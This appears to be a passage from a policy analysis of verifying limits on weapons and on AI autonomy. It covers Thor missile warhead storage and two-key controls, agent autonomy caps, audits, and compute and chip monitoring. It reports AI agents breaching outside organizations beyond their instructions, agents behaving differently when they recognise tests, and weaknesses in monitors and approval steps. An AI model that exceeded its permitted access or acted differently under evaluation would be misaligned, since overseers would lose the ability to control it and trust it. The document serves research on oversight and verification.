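Britain faced the owner's side of this problem in the late 1950s, when it agreed to accept 60 American Thor missiles with a range of 1,500 miles. The first plan was to store the warheads centrally and fit them only when a crisis developed. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, report official estimates that this would take 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, and 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. With the warheads already fitted, a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack.

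The estimates for Thor are real, but the Soviet figures here are hypothetical. Suppose the Soviet Union would have needed six hours to notice the warheads moving and another 24 to prepare its own forces, or 30 hours in total.

| Where the warheads are | Reversal time | Longer than the 30 hours the Soviet Union needs? | Shorter than Britain's 24-hour warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakenheath | 57 hours | Yes | No |
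| Main missile bases | 24 hours | No | No, with no time to spare |
| On the missiles | 15 minutes | No | Yes |

No location or delay would satisfy both countries, because the Soviet Union needs more time than Britain has. If the Soviet Union needed only ten hours, any delay between ten and 24 hours would work. Better sensors can therefore make an agreement possible by shortening the delay a rival needs.

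British officials concluded that Thor would be "largely valueless" without its warheads fitted, and in May 1960 the decision was made to fit them. But a missile submarine hidden at sea can survive an attack and prepare its missiles afterward, so its owner can accept a delay longer than the warning time. China also accepted long delays for decades by storing most of its warheads away from its missiles, though no agreement required it.

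### The race to restore readiness

Bailey and Barish's main objection was that de-alerting could make a crisis more dangerous. Each side would worry that the other was restoring its missiles faster, since whoever finished first could attack while the other side's missiles were still disabled. Crews in a hurry might also neglect safety procedures. A government might instead leave its missiles disabled for fear that restoring them would provoke an attack, but this could tempt a rival to strike first.

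The danger of a race to restore missiles depends partly on where the missing parts are stored. Suppose two countries each have 500 disabled silo missiles with three warheads apiece, and crews can restore 50 missiles a day. A country that starts two days early will have 100 missiles, with 300 warheads, before its rival has any. If it needs two warheads to destroy a silo, it can attack only 150 of the rival's 500. But if the rival has moved its warheads to ten depots, 300 warheads are far more than enough to destroy them all. Removing warheads gives the longest delay and the clearest evidence, but storing them together makes a head start a much bigger advantage. *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, a 1997 article, suggested that the United States remove the guidance units from its MX missiles and store them inside the same silos. This would avoid creating depots to attack, but the units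 would be quicker to put back.

To address the fear of a surprise attack, Blair and colleagues proposed keeping part of each force hidden. Under their plan, six American submarines carrying up to 576 warheads would remain undetectable at sea. A rival that won the race would still face retaliation, so it would gain little by attacking, and the United States would have less need to race. This argument is weaker for Russia, which would have had only two submarines at sea and one or two groups of truck-mounted missiles hidden in the field.

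Under the plan, the submarines would also need at least 24 hours to prepare for launch. Bailey and Barish argued that an attacker could use such a delay to cripple the American command system before it ordered retaliation. The delay would not make a submarine easier to find, but the United States would need some way of sending it orders a day after a nuclear attack.

The two sides also disagreed about which danger was greater. Blair and his co-authors thought a deliberate surprise attack was a remote possibility and a mistaken launch much more likely, especially as Russia's warning radars deteriorated. Bailey and Barish wrote that neither country's weapons could be fired by accident. They cited an American general who had visited Russian storage sites in 1998 and found the security excellent. But guards and fences would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning,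 the accident that worried Blair most.

States could avoid the race by keeping their missiles ready but abandoning the policy of launching on warning. Science for Peace says this change does not need verification. A state that waits for proof of an attack reduces its own risk of a mistaken launch, whether or not its rival does the same. But the rival would have no physical evidence of the change and might remain just as eager to launch quickly.

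### Two keys for one missile

Thor also had a two-key control that gave each government direct evidence that a launch required its own officer, without either having to inspect the other's procedures. British crews operated the missiles, but American officers kept control of the warheads. At the end of the 15-minute launch sequence, a British officer had to turn one key to start the launch, and an American officer had to turn another to arm the warhead. The two officers received their orders through separate chains of command.

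An agreement of this kind would let each state guarantee one human in the loop. Britain could have made sure that a British officer had to turn the British key, even though it could not have prevented the United States from automating the American one. A launch could be fully automatic only if both governments automated their keys or one of them bypassed the other's.

It was possible to get around the American key, at least at first. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways to defeat the system was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott think British crews might conceivably have armed their missiles alone in a crisis, because the United States never fitted Thor with permissive action links, the coded locks on some American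 weapons. They consider it almost inconceivable that the United States could have overridden the British veto, since only one American took part in each launch.

A turned key proves that an officer turned it, but not who gave the order. Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, had authority under certain conditions to order an attack on the Soviet Union on his own. He later said that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 he could not reach either the Air Ministry or the American bomber command by telephone, though one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact. A British officer who turned a key that week might have been carrying out Cross's decision rather than the prime minister's.

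Shared keys add almost no delay when both governments agree, but either can block a launch. An enemy can also disable the missiles by cutting one of the two chains of command. Britain could accept an American veto because the two countries expected to fight on the same side, but Russia could not give an American officer a veto over missiles meant to deter the United States.

Coded locks differ from shared keys because one state controls all the codes. Bailey and Barish describe how American launch codes were kept in a safe that two people had to open together, while Russia required three people. These precautions protect against a thief or a rogue officer, but not against a government that gives its own codes to a computer. A rival state has no role in using the lock and cannot learn from it who authorized a launch.

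Even against a rogue officer, a code lock's protection depends on where the codes are. Blair and colleagues cite a CIA warning that some Russian submarine crews might be able to launch without codes from the General Staff. They also note that for three days during the attempted coup of August 1991, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch Soviet missiles. A lock that accepted their codes would have allowed a launch they ordered.

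### Banning the whole class

If inspectors cannot distinguish permitted weapons from forbidden ones, negotiators can ban both. The INF Treaty did this for nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. SALT II used a milder version, counting every cruise missile of a type as long-range if one of them had flown more than 600 kilometers in a test.

A state that wants to break a ban on a class of weapons usually has to build and test new ones, which can take years. But members of the ban must also give up every legitimate use of the class. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up conventional missiles that their armies might have wanted, while China, which had not joined, remained free to build them. Inspectors still have to tell banned weapons from similar permitted ones, as they did when they measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted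 SS-25.

Altmann says a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best option for verification. An inspector would only need to know whether a drone could carry weapons, not whether a human or a computer controlled it. Bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons) are visible from outside. Inspectors could check for them at bases, and observers could watch for armed drones during exercises.

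The 1979 SALT II treaty contained a similar rule for pilotless aircraft. Unarmed ones did not count as cruise missiles if they looked different from cruise missiles on the outside, and the treaty barred both sides from converting them into long-range cruise missiles.

Altmann thinks it is too late for a complete ban on armed drones because about 40 countries already have them and will not give them up soon. A complete ban would also take away remotely piloted drones whose operators choose every target, which is the form of human control that a ban on autonomous weapons is supposed to preserve. The visible features he relies on, such as bomb bays and hard points, suit large aircraft better than small ones. Soldiers in Ukraine have attached grenades to commercial drones that have neither. A ban that exempted these drones could be undone in minutes by arming them, but covering them would take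 away tools that farmers and photographers use every day.

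## Declarations and audits of AI autonomy

Most proposals to limit AI autonomy concern AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Inspectors checking a ban on armed drones can look for the drones, but an agent that has to wait for human approval can run on the same chips as one that does not. So a verifier checking an autonomy cap, which limits what AI systems may do without human approval, would depend mostly on records kept by the company running the agents.

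### What a cap could limit

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, gives an example of a cap, although it does not endorse any specific one. The example would prohibit AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization". This could be read as a capability limit that bans every system able to copy itself, or as an automation limit that bans copying without a person's approval.

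A cap could also limit how long agents run unattended, how many run at once, or how much AI research they lead. The table gives an invented example of each.

| What the cap limits | Example | Record it leaves | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions without approval | A person must approve any change to an agent's permissions | Permission settings and approval logs | The company running the agent |
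| Time unattended | No agent works for more than eight hours without human input | Time-stamped session logs | The company running the agent |
| Number of agents | No company runs more than 10,000 at once | Scheduling logs and computer usage | The company, and the data center's owner if that is another firm |
| Share of research | AI leads no more than 25 percent of a company's AI research | Messages, code histories and experiment records | The company alone |

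A treaty could not require human approval for everything agents do. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If each review took ten seconds, the staffing bound used earlier for drone attacks gives 2.8 million hours of review, or a month's work for about 17,000 people. Negotiators would have to choose which actions need approval, and companies could then dispute whether a particular action was covered.

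How well the time limit works depends on what restarts the clock. An employee could type "continue" every seven hours, or an agent could stop just before the limit and pass its notes to a new agent.

Whether a company complies with a limit on the number of agents it runs depends on what counts as running. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions are idle around 80 percent of the time, waiting for human input. If that were true of all 30,000, only about 6,000 would be working at a given moment, and the company would exceed a limit of 10,000 only if idle agents counted.

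### Companies' own figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) was being done by AI. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. The levels that matter most here are AL3 and AL4. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

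By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that its own models made the ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues report that this figure had reached 5.7 by November, or about 46 hours of agent work for each person's working day.

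The two companies' figures could move in opposite directions. OpenAI's ratio would rise if it ran more agents, even if people directed all of them closely, while Anthropic's share would rise if people supervised the same agents less. An outsider also cannot easily convert one figure into the other. Anthropic's 30,000 agents, running all day, would do 90,000 eight-hour days of work every 24 hours, but to compare that with OpenAI's ratio, an outsider would need to know how many people work alongside the agents and have a rule for counting idle ones.

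AI's share of research tasks depends on how a company divides its work, so it could not serve as a treaty count like New START's limit of 700 deployed launchers. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 research tasks, which breaks a 25 percent cap. If managers split each of ten human-led tasks in two, the total rises to 110 and AI's share falls to 23.6 percent, although the work has not changed.

The share also depends on where raters draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads". At least 64 percent of Anthropic's work was at AL3, the level just below "leads". If a stricter rater moved a tenth of that work up to AL4, the share that Claude led would rise from 26 to about 32 percent. The figures also change quickly. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's AI research to leading a quarter of it in six months, which is how often the parties to New START updated their database.

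According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic says any developer could reproduce its index using the developer's own data and outside validation. Validation would catch some mistakes and discourage companies from inventing figures. But two honest companies with the same degree of automation could still report different shares because they organize their work differently.

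Negotiators might prefer to measure the AI systems themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes, among other measures, tracking how well AI performs on tests of research skills. Outsiders with access to a model could repeat such tests, but the results show how much research AI could do, not how much a company lets it do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly notes that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out requires evidence from inside the companies.

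Outsiders have already reviewed one company's evidence on automation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, and a rival government with only the published report might not have noticed the miscounted answer.

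### What an auditor could examine

An auditor working inside a company could start with its permission settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. The settings show what an agent can do without approval on the day of the audit. The company can change them as soon as the auditor leaves, so the auditor would also need logs of what agents did on other days.

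The logs are hard to review because of their volume. According to Mint, every action by agents on Anthropic's main platform first passes through an automatic monitor, which blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system examines agents' activity afterward and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people look at about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that humans at Anthropic therefore review at most about one millionth of agent activity.

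An auditor who sampled the logs at random would have to read many transcripts to find a rare violation. If agents break an approval rule in one in every 100,000 transcripts, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including a violation. A 95 percent chance requires about 300,000 transcripts, which would take about 25,000 hours to read at five minutes each.

Auditors would therefore have to trust software to do most of the reading. Casper and Mindermann warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may leave people unable to verify the oversight. One way to test the oversight is to direct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether anything catches it, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls oversight red-teaming. Like the false targets that an examiner might mix into a military's recommendations, this test measures whether the safeguard works, and nobody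 has to read 300,000 transcripts to run it.

Staff can describe habits that no log records, such as a manager approving every request without opening it. They can also report violations that their employer is hiding. Whistleblowers need protection, and sometimes a reward, to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests as a model a US financial regulator's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

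Automation reduces the number of potential witnesses. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If agents take over most of the work and only ten people remain, that chance falls to about 10 percent. Whistleblowing is therefore least likely to expose the companies that exceed an autonomy cap by the most.

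### Checking a ban on research

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and others have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The agreement would ban some AI research, and his paper considers how governments could check that researchers had stopped. It describes 28 candidate mechanisms, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them. He ranked them by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks but did not test them, so the paper provides little evidence that any of them would work.

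Several could also help to check an autonomy cap:

| Mechanism | Existing model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time auditors inside companies | Resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 | Companies have to give them extensive access |
| Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions | American executives certify their companies' financial reports | Ineffective against a highly competent cheater |
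| Records that inspectors can request | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Weaker evidence than resident auditors provide |
| AI that reviews all of a company's code | Tools that already look for bugs | Inspectors must confirm that the review always happens and that nobody has fooled the AI |

The code review could report only whether it had found a violation, which would protect the company's secrets. It would suit a ban on certain research better than an autonomy cap, because finished code may not show whether a person or an AI decided to write it. Another of Scher's ideas, testing models for unexplained improvements, has the same limitation. A sudden improvement might show that banned research had continued, but not whether a person or an AI had led it.

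For companies that have declared their work, Scher favors automated monitoring that calls in humans only when needed. For secret projects, he thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would work best. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify such a ban.

### Testing whether people understand the work

A company can obey an approval rule while its staff approve work they do not understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looked at raw code anymore. They propose an audit that works like the oral examination for a doctoral thesis:

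1. Auditors embedded in the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how it trains its models. They choose some at random and others because few people seem to have reviewed them.
2. They study the code, results and records before telling the people responsible.
3. They call those people to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the material just for the audit.
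4. For perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain how the work was designed, how it behaves and why they made particular choices. They may use AI to find files but not to answer questions.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the work until the staff have fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cost a whole unit its authority to release systems.

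Staff must understand what they built and how they tested it, but they do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. Each important aspect must have at least one person who can answer questions about it.

As with missile inspections, a small random sample could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of choosing projects at random.

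Bodkin and colleagues studied public software projects from 224 organizations to find out whether human review was already declining. They compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other code. People still formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use.

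Part of the explanation may be that reviewers had much more to read. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers had made as many comments as before, the number of comments per line would have fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level. Each line still received less discussion, though reviewers may not have become careless. Public projects also differ from the private research that the audits are meant for, and a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it.

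No company has tried a comprehension audit, and the grading standards are still rough. Auditors who depend on a company's cooperation might hesitate to fail it. The audits also would not measure how much research AI led, because a team could pass by carefully studying work that an AI had done almost alone. If a cap is meant to keep people able to notice and correct an AI's mistakes, requiring them to understand the research may be better than limiting the percentage that AI leads.

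### Violations the owner has not noticed

A government can count its missiles to find out whether it has exceeded a missile limit, but a company can exceed an autonomy cap without anyone there deciding to, because an agent can go beyond its instructions.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*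 (2026). Pistillo and colleagues write that such incidents involved all the leading AI companies and that every incident began with systems the companies were using internally.

If a treaty had required OpenAI to declare any violations on 15 July, an official could honestly have declared none. Raeder's first denial that a German submarine had sunk the *Athenia* was also sincere but false. A false declaration about agents is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than a false count of missiles. Punishment also deters less, since nobody at the company has weighed the gain from cheating against the consequences of being caught, but the threat of it could still persuade companies to spend more on monitoring.

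A treaty could allow for accidents by requiring companies to report them within a few days of discovery, and treating a late report or a missing monitor as the violation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty made a similar allowance for slight, unintended breaches. However, a state might call a deliberate violation a malfunction. Investigators could check whether anybody had widened the agent's permissions beforehand and whether the company restricted it afterward, but a cheater who planned ahead could make both checks suggest an accident.

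Agents may also behave differently when they recognize a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from ones that developers had trained to misbehave. An auditor who relied on such tests could approve an agent that would later ignore its limits, and the company might not know about the problem either.

### Promises and laws in 2026

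On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for government regulation and a slower pace of AI development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic promised to admit evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Raj adds that the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measures. OpenAI made a similar commitment. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company promised to let evaluators test whether staff understood their work.

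President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that companies would pace development safely by themselves.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

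Bodkin and colleagues cite 2026 legislation in Illinois and New York among the rules leading developers to adopt more formal procedures. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company operating in several states may have to follow more than one set of rules.

These steps had not produced a common measure of autonomy by November. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies were still disclosing their progress voluntarily and sporadically, each by its own metrics. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to convene a task force and draft a minimum standard quickly. The standard would focus on how much companies let AI review work and make decisions, since AI already does most of the coding.

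### Audits at home and between rivals

The White House accord, the state laws and the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could all help Americans oversee American companies. They would do much less to reassure China, and a Chinese audit of Chinese companies would do little to reassure the United States.

| | A government audits its own companies | Rival states audit each other |
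|---|---|---|
| Who might be cheating | The company | The company, its government or both |
| How auditors get in | By contract or law | Only if the other state consents |
| What a leak could expose | Business secrets | Business secrets and military weaknesses |
| What follows a violation | Fines, prosecution or an order to stop | Protests, sanctions or the end of the agreement |

A national regulator can usually assume that its own government wants the rules to work, but a rival country cannot, because that government might have ordered the violation and told the auditors to keep quiet. Reports from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are good evidence for American regulators, but a foreign government would have to take them on trust.

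Letting the rival send its own auditors would remove that problem, but a state may prefer no agreement to one that gives foreign auditors the same access as employees. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests an impartial international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Staff from several countries might be more credible than either side's own auditors, but they would need much the same access.

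The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development in several countries at once. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped alone, others would take the lead. An autonomy cap has the same problem, because a company that waits for human approval will fear falling behind a rival that does not.

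Auditors can examine only the places they know about. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but Scher notes that no member has used this right. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a ban on AI research. The problem grows as AI becomes able to do research by itself, because a secret project then needs mainly computing power and few human experts who might reveal it.

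## Limiting chips and computation in place of autonomy

An AI project needs chips even if it employs few people, and inspectors can count the chips. Several researchers have therefore proposed limiting or monitoring computation instead of trying to establish whether a person approved an AI system's actions. This replaces a rule about operation with a physical condition, as storing warheads away from missiles does. Most of the proposals aim to stop the development of dangerous AI, so they suit some autonomy caps much better than others.

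### A ceiling on training

Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. They measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one piece of arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It would limit training as follows:

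1. Each country locates every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days it brings these clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.
2. Developers may carry out training runs below 10²² FLOP without approval.
3. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers submit their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an agreed list.
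4. Nobody may carry out a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or give a model that already exists more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The number of chips determines how long a run takes:

time = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip).

At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in training.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
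|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

The first row helps explain the choice of 16 chips. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. A government with 100,000 chips in a declared data center, however, could expel the inspectors and reach the banned level in three hours. It would gain little from that run, because developers had already trained more powerful models by 2025. But a run of 100 times the limit would take only 12 days, which leaves rivals little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but it would also end uses of AI that they consider safe.

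People who propose limits on computation would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they settle for computation as "an available proxy". Computation is a weaker proxy for autonomy than for capability. It indicates roughly how capable a model will be, but a company decides how much to let the model do alone.

### Checking that chips only run existing models

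The draft treaty permits inference (running a trained model), so inspectors would have to distinguish it from training in data centers that can do both.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes limiting how fast data can pass between groups of chips as a promising method. This would hinder training more than inference, because groups that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its parameters, while each group can answer users by itself.

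Suppose a group of 128 chips produces 128,000 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text that takes up about four bytes, so the group sends out about half a megabyte a second. If it were instead helping to train a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, it would have to send 200,000 megabytes whenever it shared a full update. A link that carries one megabyte a second is fast enough for the text but would take more than two days to carry one update, and a training run can need many thousands of updates.

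Inspectors could enforce this limit by examining the equipment, without seeing any code. But the limit doesn't prevent training inside a group. By the earlier formula, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without help from any other group, so enforcing the treaty's ban would require smaller groups or another check. Barnett (2026) also warns in *The Closing Window* that developers may learn to train dangerous models across many small, separate clusters.

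Another check is compute accounting. A data center records what each chip did, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that the unverified chip time was too short for a banned run. This leaves little margin for error. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 96 percent of them, the other 4 percent are still just enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

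A stricter rule would allow chips to run only approved models. Inspectors could record the hash of a model's parameters when they approve it, then compare that hash with the hash of whatever the chips load. They would need a trustworthy report of what the chips have loaded.

### Signed reports and repeated calculations

An inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. The main candidate methods are attestation, in which the chip produces signed evidence, and recomputation, in which inspectors repeat some of the calculations.

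For attestation, secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software records which model the chip ran and on which inputs, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. An inspector can check the signature and compare the model's hash with the approved list without seeing the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that the records must be complete, because otherwise an owner could delete the ones that showed a violation.

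The method fails if the owner can extract the key or replace the software. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such security features as mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

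Recomputation depends less on the owner's chips:

1. The owner declares the model it ran, the inputs and the results.
2. Devices on the network cables, called taps, keep a random sample of the data passing between chips.
3. Inspectors choose pieces of the declared work at random and repeat them in a small data center that both sides have secured.
4. They compare the results with the owner's declaration and with the data from the taps.

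As with drone recordings, if one piece in 100 was false, a random sample of a few hundred would probably include a false one. Repeating a calculation can give slightly different results even when the owner is honest, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches, and an owner might construct false results that fall within the margin. Inspectors could report only whether the owner had passed, although Daley warns that even limited reports from monitored chips can reveal secrets.

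### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Security flaws and manufacturers that inspectors may not trust |
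| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use that should match the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
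| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

According to the study, whistleblower programs are ready to implement, but owners could probably get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. The study's methods are also designed for activities that use thousands of chips for months, so a small deployment of agents might escape notice altogether. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

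Other assessments vary widely. Scher and Thiergart think that most methods need years of research but that engineers could probably design and test one tamper-resistant device for existing chips in under two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts' estimates for verification hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

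*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on this technology as a small group. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* covers two of their projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses DiFR, a technique for comparing a model's outputs with those of a trusted copy. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers for a government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the monitoring. The red team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo gives no results from either pilot, so it is too early to tell whether these systems would withstand a government determined to cheat.

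David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026) that the verification tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training immediately would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers. Under the draft treaty, owners would likewise have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check.

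### From agents to chips

Suppose a treaty allowed each company to run no more than 10,000 AI agents at once, and negotiators wanted to express this as a number of chips. Apart from the H100's maximum speed, the figures in this calculation are illustrative:

1. A working agent produces 50 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents produce 500,000.
2. The model has 100 billion parameters. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP for each parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.
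3. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If inference achieves a fifth of this, the chip produces about 1,000 tokens a second.
4. The company therefore needs 500,000 / 1,000 = 500 chips.

A company could buy faster chips, so negotiators would do better to limit total computing power than the number of chips. They would also have to lower the limit as models became more efficient, because a company could double the number of agents by using a model half the size. American officials already measure chips by computing power. A planned export rule would set its threshold at about 750 H100s, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. On the figures above, a data center of that size could run 15,000 agents. A 16-chip cluster, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could run 320.

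The calculation does not account for whether anyone supervises the agents. The same 500 chips can serve 10,000 agents that never wait for a person, or 50,000 that spend four-fifths of their time waiting for one. Both arrangements produce 500,000 tokens a second, and their power use could be similar.

Chip monitoring could still help disprove a claim of human approval by supplying the number of actions for the staffing bound. If an agent's average action takes 1,000 tokens, 500 chips can support about 43 million actions a day. Reviewing each for ten seconds would take 120,000 hours, or 12,000 people working ten-hour shifts. If the chips are fully busy and the company has only 2,000 employees, people cannot have reviewed every action. But inspectors would not know which actions people had reviewed, or whether those were the ones that mattered.

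### More autonomy on the same chips

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The model writes text proposing an action, such as sending an email. The program reads the text, decides whether to ask a person for approval, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step.

A company can make the agent more autonomous by changing only this program. It can remove the approval step or keep it only for payments above $10,000. It can give the agent a password that lets it delete files as well as read them. It can let the program run for a week instead of an hour. None of these changes requires another chip or alters the model's parameters, so the model's hash would still match the one inspectors approved.

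The program doesn't need an AI chip and can run on a computer in another country. The draft treaty asks countries to avoid keeping ordinary computers in declared facilities, because they make the AI chips harder to monitor. The approval step would therefore probably run somewhere inspectors never visit. The treaty's definition of the methods used to create advanced models also excludes prompting, or changing the instructions a model receives. This exclusion makes sense for a treaty about training, but it would let a company tell its agents to stop asking for permission without using a restricted method.

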